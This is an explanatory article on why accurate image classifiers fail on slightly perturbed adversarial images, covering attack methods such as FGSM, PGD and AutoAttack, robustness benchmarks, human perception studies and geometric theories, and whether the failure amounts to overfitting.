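# Why accurate image classifiers fail on imperceptibly altered images, and how this relates to overfitting

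## What counts as an imperceptible change, and which gaps are in question

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered so that a classifier mislabels it while a person would still give the original label. In the best-known cases, a neural network that correctly labels almost every ordinary test photograph may call a school bus an ostrich after pixel changes that are very hard to see. Researchers have known about this weakness of deep networks since 2013 but have not removed it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, still judge networks to be far less robust than human vision.

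Overfitting is an obvious possible explanation for adversarial examples. A classifier overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that do not carry over to new ones, and it then usually scores much higher on the training images than on new images. Whether adversarial examples are a case of overfitting depends on which gap between scores one measures, and people in this debate measure at least three different gaps. These gaps mean little without a definition of a small change and a way to find the small changes that cause misclassification.

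### Images, classifiers and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. An ordinary image file stores each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get values between 0 and 1. The standard test dataset for this work is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cat, truck and aeroplane. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers. Networks typically receive images from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Mathematically, an image's list of numbers is a vector x, a point in a space with one dimension per number.

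The classifier computes a score for each class from an image x, and its label is the class with the highest score. The softmax formula converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on an image x whose true label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, which is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large when y gets little probability. Standard training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over a training set of unaltered, correctly labelled images. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly in a separate test set not used for training.

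Now add a perturbation δ, a second list of numbers, one for each value in the image. The perturbation budget ε caps its size, and there are two common ways to measure size:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget of ε means that every value may move by up to ε, all of them at once if need be.
- The ℓ2 norm is the total length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A large move in one place uses up budget that is then missing elsewhere.

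The usual ℓ∞ limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every colour value in the picture move up or down by about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120, for example, may become anything from 112 to 128. The usual ℓ2 limit is 0.5, which allows a change of about 2.3 steps out of 255 in each of the picture's 3,072 values, or a change of half the full range in a single value.

### The 2013 discovery

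Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took an image x and a wrong label l and looked for the nearest image that the network would label l. Written out, the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here r is the perturbation, f(x + r) is the label that the network gives to the altered image, and m is the number of pixel values. The last condition only ensures that x + r is a valid image. This problem is hard to solve exactly for a deep network, so they instead minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l), a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched over the weight c for a small perturbation that did produce the label l. This would give the true minimum if the loss were convex, but a network's loss is not, so smaller perturbations than theirs may exist.

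The best-known result involves AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time. Szegedy and colleagues show photographs that AlexNet labelled correctly, each beside an altered copy that it labelled "ostrich". They picked the examples at random and discarded none afterwards. The average distortion over 64 of these examples was 0.006508. For handwritten digits, the paper defines distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the AlexNet figure uses the same formula, a typical pixel value changed by about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 255.

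"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reported finding an imperceptibly altered version of every sample tried that fooled the network, for every network studied. Many of these images also fooled networks trained on different images. This seemed hard to reconcile with high test accuracy, and the paper tentatively suggested that adversarial images are extremely improbable, so a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to virtually every test image, much as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line.

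### How to find a harmful perturbation

The 2013 search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value alone increased slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's parameters, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the image. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel value shifts by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. In a linear classifier with two classes, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit raises the loss more, but in a deep network the step only approximates the most damaging change.

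Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, with a step of ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record once GoogLeNet has rescaled its input. They chose that size because a file with 8 bits per value discards everything finer than 1/255 of the range, so they reasoned that a sensible classifier should not respond to changes below that precision. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a larger step of 0.1 made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of the altered test images, and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

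One step has an evident weakness. The gradient describes the loss right around x, and the attack then jumps to the edge of the budget, where the slope may be quite different. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard attack, takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

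xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π returns any value that a step carries outside the budget to the nearest allowed point, and keeps every value between 0 and 1. The algorithm usually starts from a random point within the budget.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 can rise no higher than 128. The random start might put it at 117. If the gradient shows that more red raises the loss, the value goes to 119, then 121, and so on up to 127. The next step would take it to 129, so projection returns it to 128. If the gradient changes sign along the way because the other 3,071 values have also changed, the value starts to decrease. After 20 such steps, the attacker checks the classifier's label. Many evaluations repeat the whole run from new random starts and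 keep the worst outcome for each image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), for example, used three.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several test images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart, but the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not find perturbations with much higher loss than those PGD finds.

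### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. Although a successful attack proves that a harmful perturbation exists, a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might have found it. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that calculating robust accuracy exactly for budgets of this kind is NP-hard (no efficient method is known, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists), even for networks with a single layer. Papers therefore typically report the share of images on which their own attack failed, and the true figure can only be equal or lower. Mathematical certificates give lower bounds, but these are often far too pessimistic.

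Mądry and colleagues measured how the accuracy of a single CIFAR-10 network varied with the attack. They had used adversarial training, which alters the training images at each step to raise the network's current loss. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under the one-step gradient-sign attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps.

Many defences looked good because nobody had attacked them hard enough, and Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified some of the reasons. PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall below the highest loss it could reach, whatever the step size. PGD can also fail because of the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability extremely close to one, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds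 it to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. A designer can cause this, even by accident, without making the network any more robust, because multiplying all the class scores by a large constant pushes the predicted class's probability towards one but leaves every label unchanged. PGD was ineffective against one published CIFAR-10 network until Croce and Hein divided its class scores by a constant.

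Their remedy is AutoAttack, a bundle of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss. It halves its step size when progress stalls and resumes from the best point so far.
- Auto-PGD with a different loss, which takes the correct class's lead over a rival class and divides it by the spread among the top scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant then cancels out.
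- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, much as the 2013 search did.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all. It tries random changes and watches the scores, so vanishing gradients cannot hide anything from it.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks in the bundle fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the bundle on 49 published networks with deterministic defences. Robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one network, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and by more than 30 for eight. For the exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the published one came from an attack that used far more computation. On one CIFAR-10 network with 93.52% clean accuracy and a published robust accuracy of 31.4%, Auto-PGD alone gave a robust accuracy of 89.48% with cross-entropy and zero with the other loss.

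These results also weaken the conjecture that PGD finds nearly the worst case. Averaged over 43 networks, the best ordinary version of PGD with cross-entropy left 54.84% of images correctly classified, while Auto-PGD with the new loss left 48.53%. An average error of six points is tolerable, but most of the error comes from a minority of networks, where it is very large, and a reader of the original papers could not have told which ones.

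RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. It fixes the budgets (8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet) and independently re-tests every entry. It excludes three kinds of classifier that tend to frustrate attacks without being more robust: those whose gradients are zero by construction, those with a random component, and those that run an optimisation for each input. The second exclusion rules out randomised smoothing, which classifies by majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, even though that method comes with a mathematical guarantee. The leaderboard also lists any attack that beats AutoAttack. For the three entries that led the CIFAR-10 table when Croce and colleagues described it, stronger attacks lowered the measured accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. This is reassuring about those networks,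 though the measured accuracies are still upper bounds on their robustness.

### Three gaps

Measuring clean and robust accuracy on both training and test images gives four numbers. Three of the differences between them matter here. The last column gives these differences for a standard WideResNet-28-10, a common type of image network. Salvatore and colleagues tested it with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and found a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

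| Gap | Definition | Standard WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard generalisation gap | clean accuracy on training images minus clean accuracy on test images | at most 5.22 points |
| Robust generalisation gap | robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images | probably close to 0 |
| Accuracy–robustness gap | clean accuracy minus robust accuracy, both on test images | 94.78 points |

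The first entry follows from the fact that accuracy on the training images cannot exceed 100%. The second is inferred. Standard networks seem to have no protection against attack even on their training images. Szegedy and colleagues reduced their digit classifiers' accuracy to 0% by altering the images they were trained on. If robust accuracy is about zero on both training and test images, the difference is also about zero. Only the third gap is large, and it involves no training images.

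This is why people disagree about whether the failure is overfitting. Textbook overfitting appears as a large standard generalisation gap, and in this network that gap is small. The robust generalisation gap is also a difference between training and test performance, so a large one also counts as overfitting. But it can appear only once a network has some robust accuracy on its training images, and standard training produces almost none. The accuracy–robustness gap is the one that surprised people in 2013. A method that shrinks one of these three gaps may leave the others unchanged or widen them.

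The two gaps also differ in the direction of their measurement error. Attacks overestimate robust accuracy, so they underestimate the accuracy–robustness gap, which is at least 41.5 points (87.3 minus 45.8) for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They can overestimate or underestimate the robust generalisation gap, because it is the difference between two robust accuracies that may be overestimated by different amounts.

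### Is the change really imperceptible?

A norm only roughly measures what people notice. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same, yet at every sharp edge the values change by far more than 8/255. Conversely, a faint pattern over a plain sky can be visible well within the budget. Mądry and colleagues say they chose the ℓ∞ budget to capture perceptual similarity and that better notions of it remain to be found. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient.

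According to Croce and colleagues, researchers chose the usual budgets so that the true label should stay the same, which is a weaker condition than invisibility. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the customary ℓ∞ budget is 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. A change that large is easy to see, but the digit is still readable. Mądry and colleagues note that a budget above 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image uniform grey, which removes the label too. The average AlexNet distortion of 2013 was probably imperceptible, but it is safer to call a change of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 easy to overlook and harmless to the label.

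Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested whether such changes affect people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, a study with 38 volunteers. They designed perturbations to fool ten ImageNet networks at once, after adding to each network a layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. The perturbations were large enough for viewers to see on the screen, at 32 steps out of 255. Each image appeared for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to cut off further processing, and the volunteer pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". As a control, some images carried the same perturbation upside down, which has almost identical statistics but hardly affects networks.

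Most volunteers made more mistakes with the real perturbation than with the flipped one (22 of 35 on cats and dogs, 16 of 24 on spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 on broccoli and cabbage). In another condition, neither button was correct (an aeroplane, for instance, with a perturbation towards "dog"), and volunteers chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance would predict. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the real perturbation increased errors by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. Its first experiment has the same design and participant counts, so it is apparently the same data and not a replication.

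Veerabadran and colleagues concede that the 32-step perturbation in that experiment may simply cover up the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. When people could look for as long as they liked, their error rate was still 13.5% with the real perturbation, compared with 8.9% with the control, which fits that explanation.

Three further experiments, with nearly 400 participants each, avoid the problem. Participants saw two almost identical versions of a picture, with no time limit, and chose which was more like, for example, a cat. In the first experiment, the picture did show the class in question, and one perturbation pushed networks towards that class while the other pushed them away from it. In the second, one version carried a perturbation towards a wrong class and the other carried the mirror image of that perturbation. In the third, the two versions carried perturbations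 towards two different wrong classes. Budgets ranged from 2 to 16 steps out of 255. People chose the version that networks would choose more often than the 50% expected by chance, by about 3 to 5 percentage points in the first of these experiments and 5 to 7 in the other two. The bias grew with the budget. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, add that the bias was reliably present even at 2 steps, and that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

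Other studies of whether people agree with machine errors have mixed results. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate which label a machine will give to a fooling image, but many of their images were television static or collages rather than faintly altered photographs. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell to near chance once they controlled which images and answer options were used. The paired-image experiments of 2023 are better evidence about subtle changes because both images on the screen are versions of the same picture, so participants cannot choose between them by what the picture plainly shows.

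So these perturbations do affect human vision, but only slightly. A change of 8/255 reduces the WideResNet's accuracy from 94.78% to zero. Changes of similar size shift people's forced choices between two nearly identical images by a few percentage points, and those people still clearly see that the picture shows a vase.

These studies don't show that people are immune to adversarial examples in general. Nobody can compute the gradient of a human visual system, so every perturbation was designed to fool networks, in the hope that it would also fool people. Such a test can miss a large weakness. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept an accuracy of about 86%, almost the same as on unaltered images, when the perturbations were computed on an ordinarily trained copy of it, but fell to 45.8% when they were computed on the network itself. The first test alone would have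 made it look nearly immune, and only that kind of test has been possible on people.

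## How tiny pixel changes add up in high dimensions

Changes as small as 8/255 per colour value can reduce a standard network's accuracy to zero. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because a classifier adds up contributions from thousands of inputs, and an attacker can make all the small changes push the total in the same direction. This explanation doesn't depend on overfitting or on anything specific to deep networks.

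### The linear account

The argument is clearest for a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and chooses the class according to whether the total lies above or below a threshold:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker wants to raise the score and may change every input by up to ε. The best choice is to add ε where the weight is positive and subtract ε where it is negative. Each input then raises the score by ε times the size of its weight. If the weights have an average size of m, the total change is:

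worst-case change = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by ε. Some changes raise the score and others lower it, so they largely cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues note that the average effect of such noise is zero. Its typical size follows from the rule that the variances of independent terms add up. If every weight has size m, each term has variance ε²m² and the total has variance nε²m². The square root of that is the standard deviation:

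typical random change = εm√n

The attack therefore moves the score √n times as far as random noise of the same size per pixel. This ratio is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) and about 388 for an ImageNet image (150,528 values). The ratio is somewhat smaller when the weights differ in size (about 44 and 310 if they follow a bell curve), but it still grows with √n.

This is why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack. For random noise to move the score of a CIFAR-10 image as far as an attack at 8/255 does, each change would have to be 55 times as large, which is more than the whole range of pixel values from 0 to 1. With equal weights, changes of 8/255 with random signs have less than a one in 10¹⁶⁶ chance of moving the score even half as far as the worst case.

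Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The worst-case change at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The pattern of plus and minus signs in that change doesn't look to a person like anything that separates a 3 from a 7.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for small pixel changes to add up. Many use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. When the researchers steadily increased ε along the attack direction for one digit, a deep network's ten class scores moved in clearly straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 conjecture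 that adversarial images are scattered among ordinary ones like rational numbers on a line. It suggests instead that a whole region of misclassified images begins a short distance from the original in a suitable direction.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also tested whether different models make the same mistakes, using adversarial examples generated on a deep network. When the deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same label 84.6% of the time. For the deep network and a radial basis function (RBF) network, the figure was only 54.3%. An RBF network is strongly non-linear and responds only to images close to a stored template. It misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 97.6% for a deep network. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and the deeper versions that resisted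 attack could not fit their training images well.

### Dimension increases the signal too

A linear classifier with many inputs isn't necessarily vulnerable, even though an attack can shift its score by εmn, because the difference between the classes is also a sum over n inputs. For example, a classifier might separate dark pictures, with every value at 0.3, from bright ones, with every value at 0.7. If all the weights are 1 and the threshold is 0.5n, each picture scores 0.2n away from the threshold, while an attack at 8/255 moves the score by only about 0.03n. Both quantities grow in proportion to n, so adding inputs doesn't make this classifier more vulnerable.

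More generally, a linear classifier withstands every perturbation within the budget if an image's score is further from the threshold than ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|). Goodfellow and colleagues derive a training objective for linear classifiers that includes this quantity, and minimising the objective favours weights whose total size is small compared with the scores' distances from the threshold. Training can therefore make a linear model robust wherever the classes differ by enough in enough pixels. This contradicts their conclusion that linear models lack the capacity to resist, which they base on the fact that a linear function cannot be constant around each training image and still give different images different outputs. A label is robust as long as the score stays on the correct side of the threshold, even if the score varies.

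So high dimension makes a classifier vulnerable only when it depends on differences that are small in each pixel. Salvatore and colleagues cite a related objection from Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, who argued in 2016 that linearity is not a sufficient explanation and that the tilt of the decision boundary matters more. Ordinary images hardly vary in some directions. A boundary can tilt far in such a direction without misclassifying any ordinary image, but it then passes so close to these images that a small change in that direction moves them across it.

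### Networks are less linear along attack directions

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, directly tested the assumption that networks are nearly linear. A ReLU network divides the space of images into a very large number of regions and is exactly linear within each one. Their algorithm computes every point where a straight line through image space crosses from one region to the next. They applied it to the line from a test image to an adversarial version made with the gradient-sign step, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

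The line from an image to its adversarial version, the attack line, crossed many regions, although both images would lie in the same region if the linear account were literally true. In normally trained networks, attack lines crossed regions more densely than the random lines did, by a median factor of 1.36. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so the difference is only a tendency. The crossings matter because the network's slope changed along the way, with gradients on the attack line differing from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

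Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that they have falsified the assumption behind the linear account. They have refuted the strict version, in which one linear function describes the network all the way from the original image to the attacked one. Salvatore and colleagues add that if the network were truly linear, attacks with many steps would do no better than attacks with one, but in practice they do much better. A weaker version survives, because the sum over pixels only requires the score to keep changing in the attacker's favor as the perturbation grows, and the success of one-step attacks shows that it often does. A gradient with thousands of entries can change a great deal overall while its component along the perturbation keeps the same sign.

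Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attack crossed up to five times fewer regions for the same change of input. If too much linearity caused the vulnerability, robust networks should be less linear than ordinary ones. The formula εmn may reconcile these findings, because the damage depends on m, the steepness of the function. A function that is almost flat around an image is nearly linear there and also very hard to attack.

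### Networks with random weights

Mathematicians have proved that attacks succeed on untrained networks. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, study fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The weights are random numbers drawn from a bell curve, as they usually are before training, and the sign of the output determines the label.

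With the inputs and weights on their usual scale, an image with d values has a length of about √d, while the network's output and the length of its gradient are both around 1, however large d is. A step of length about 1 against the gradient can therefore change the output by about its own size, which is enough to flip its sign. This step is only about 1/55 of the image's length for 3,072 values and 1/388 for 150,528, apart from constants that depend on the network. Montanari and Wu prove that the probability of this flip approaches one as d grows, for layers of any width, whereas earlier theorems restricted the width. Their proof also requires the network to be approximately linear only along the gradient, not in every direction around the image.

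Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, took longer to analyze. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that one gradient step flips the output of a random convolutional network with probability at least 0.95. The step is again about 1/√d of the image's length if most pixel values are well away from zero. This is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a perturbation of that order. The proof assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that width doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next, and that the units are smooth, which excludes ReLU.

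A simplified version of their argument, in which the attacker follows the gradient continuously, rests on three facts that hold with high probability:

- The output for the image is no larger than some number a.
- The gradient at the image has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C from the image, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore has a length of at least 2C/3 everywhere within that distance. An attacker who follows it downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output becomes negative.

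These theorems show that small perturbations can have large effects without overfitting, because an untrained network has seen no images whose peculiarities it could have learnt. However, such a network's clean accuracy is no better than guessing, so the theorems do not explain why a network that has learnt to recognise cats should lose that ability under attack. The results are also hard to extend to trained networks. The proof for convolutional networks requires the gradient to change by at most a third of C near the image, whereas Sotoudeh and Thakur measured changes of over 250% in trained ones. Montanari and Wu mention a 2022 theorem about trained two-layer ReLU networks, but it covers only training sets of up to √d images. For CIFAR-10 that would be 55 images, and the actual training set has 50,000.

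### Does geometry make vulnerability unavoidable?

Three papers from 2018 made the stronger claim that high-dimensional geometry produces adversarial examples for any classifier. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied points on two concentric spheres and argued that even an excellent classifier of these points has adversarial examples. Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues obtained a similar result for any classifier of images that a smooth function generates from random numbers. Ali Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar result for images spread through the whole cube of possible pixel values.

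All three rely on the concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces in which almost every point lies close to any set that fills half the space. For example, images of pure noise, with every value random between 0 and 1, can be divided into those with an average brightness above 0.5 and those below. A noise image's distance from the boundary between the two groups has a standard deviation of about 0.29 in the ℓ2 norm, however many pixels the image has. The typical distance between two noise images with n values each is √(n/6), which is about 23 for 3,072 values and 158 for 150,528. Nearly every noise image is therefore much closer to the boundary than to a typical other image.

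Shafahi and colleagues' theorem concerns a classifier that assigns each point in the cube [0, 1]ⁿ to a class. It makes two assumptions about the class in question, say cats:

- The classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to "cat".
- The probability density of real cat images never exceeds some number U, so cat images do not crowd too tightly into any part of the cube.

A random cat image is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance of ε of an image with a different label, with a probability of at least:

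1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

If cat images were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1. The theorem would then guarantee that at least 85% of them were vulnerable at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of ε = 0.5, and over 99% at ε = 1. Because the theorem covers every classifier, no training method could bring the vulnerable share below these bounds.

That generality is also a reason to doubt that the theorem describes photographs. A person who labels images is also a classifier, and would call far less than half of the cube "cat". If the second assumption held with a small U, changes within the usual budget would alter how people label most cat pictures. Researchers chose that budget because such changes normally don't affect people's labels, so one of the assumptions must fail.

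Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how badly the density assumption fails. For each class in three image collections, they computed the volume of a box that just contains all the images of the class, with its sides aligned to the directions in which those images vary. They express the volume as exp(−λn), so a larger λ means a smaller box. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, and the box fills about one part in 10¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube, so the density inside must reach at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷ somewhere. With a U that large, the theorem guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 28, more than the typical distance between two images of pure noise. The guarantee is even weaker at higher resolution, as λ rose to 2.91 at 96 by 96 pixels.

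These volumes are rough. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had only 300 photographs per class of seed, so they added about 100 rotated, cropped or otherwise altered copies of each one. The box may be too small for seeds in general. But λ would have to be over a thousand times smaller for the theorem to guarantee anything at a budget of 0.5.

Even if a proof that adversarial examples are inevitable fails, robust classifiers may not exist. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Ambar Pal and colleagues that a robust classifier is possible only if at least one class occupies an exponentially small volume. Pal's condition for guaranteeing one also requires the classes to be far enough apart. Real images appear to meet the volume requirement, but nobody has a practical way to check the separation. Montanari and Wu point out that the geometric theorems could at best explain why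 adversarial examples are everywhere, not why a single gradient step finds one.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues then tested whether more pixels make attacks easier. They shrank the same high-resolution pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, rather than comparing CIFAR-10 with ImageNet, which differ in content as well as size. The pictures came from three collections: the vegetable seeds, 30 kinds of food, and images from ten AI image generators, where the task was to name the generator. For each collection and resolution, they built 16 classifiers by combining four architectures with four treatments (no defence, adversarial training, JPEG compression of the input, and denoising of the input), for a total of 192.

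Their attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change an image. It took small gradient steps until the label changed, and they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool a classifier on 90% of the test images it had labelled correctly. The table shows the most robust classifier at the lowest and highest resolutions. Its figures are calculated from the reported mean squared changes, and the typical change is the root mean square.

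| Images | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | Total ℓ2 length, 64 pixels | Total ℓ2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 steps of 255 | 1.7 steps | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 steps | 1.9 steps | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 2.2 steps | 0.5 steps | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Attacks needed much smaller changes per pixel at high resolution in all three collections, but the decrease was smaller than the theory predicts. In the theorems on random networks and on evenly spread images, the total length of a successful perturbation stays about the same as pixels are added, so with 39 times as many values, the mean squared change per value should fall by a factor of 39. It fell by factors of only about 6 for food, 15 for seeds and 22 for AI-generated images, so the total length grew in each case.

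The number of pixels also cannot be the whole cause. A classifier could average each 4-by-4 block of pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide, then pass the resulting 64-pixel-wide picture to a low-resolution classifier. To fool it, an attacker would have to change the block averages as much as they would have to change the pixels when attacking the low-resolution classifier directly. This takes at least the same mean squared change per value, so the classifier would be no more vulnerable at 256 pixels than at 64. The classifiers in the experiment did become more vulnerable, so they must have responded to the extra detail in a way that an attacker could exploit.

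One of the four architectures supports this reading. It uses the image encoder of CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on pictures with captions, and first rescales every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, so the encoder always receives the same number of inputs. Attacks on the undefended version still became easier as resolution rose, and on the food pictures the mean squared change fell by a factor of 6.5 between 64 and 400 pixels. At higher resolutions, the attacker could put finer patterns into the picture, and the picture itself had more detail.

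Forcing a particular wrong label required a larger change than causing any mistake, but not prohibitively larger. On the food pictures, the mean squared change was 3.6 times as large at 64 pixels and 2.6 times as large at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that under assumptions like those of the 2018 theorem, the extra change needed becomes negligible as dimension grows. For the AI-generated images, however, the ratio was higher at 400 pixels than at 64. The researchers leave open whether the effect of resolution comes from geometry, the structure of real images or the design of neural networks.

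### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues propose that the relevant dimension is that of the set of images a network confidently assigns to a class, such as all possible images to which it gives a probability above 0.9 of being a cat. Most of these images look nothing like cats. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction of image space, any picture of a dog will be close to some image in the set.

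To sample the set, they start from an image of pure noise and repeatedly adjust it in the direction that raises the probability of "cat", keeping every value between 0 and 1. They stop as soon as the probability passes 0.9. From many such samples they estimate the number of dimensions in which the set extends, mainly with the participation ratio:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

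Here D is the number of values in an image, and each λ (unrelated to the λ for box volumes above) is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 1 if the samples vary in only one direction and D if they vary equally in all directions.

For the standard WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, while for real photographs of a class it was about 10. A different estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, and its ratio was just as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

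A simplified model connects dimension to distance. Let the set be a solid ellipsoid that extends in d of the D directions, with a random centre. Between two random points in the cube, the expected squared difference is 1/6 in every direction. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid has no extent, nothing reduces this difference, so they contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, only the part of the distance that lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. With R as its typical radius:

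expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

In simulations by Salvatore and colleagues with D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one of full dimension. Even the smaller figure is a distance of about 7, while the longest perturbation within the 8/255 budget is about 1.7. The researchers acknowledge that one cannot calculate the distance from the dimension alone. In their model, a ball of radius 1 that extends in all 3,072 directions would still have an expected squared distance of about 470, because it is so small.

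They then tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from the RobustBench leaderboard, with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had sets of lower dimension, and starting images had to be changed more to reach them. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, far above that of photographs. For the few classes with the lowest ratios, around 80 to 140 in one network, some samples looked like a horse, a dog or a deer. All the samples from the standard network looked like noise. A smaller test on ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

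It is much less certain that low dimension causes robustness. Salvatore and colleagues argue for a causal link only within the ellipsoid model, and none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of these sets. Training against attacks makes a network less sensitive to small changes. This lower sensitivity alone could raise the network's robust accuracy and also increase how much a noise image must change before the network classifies it as a cat.

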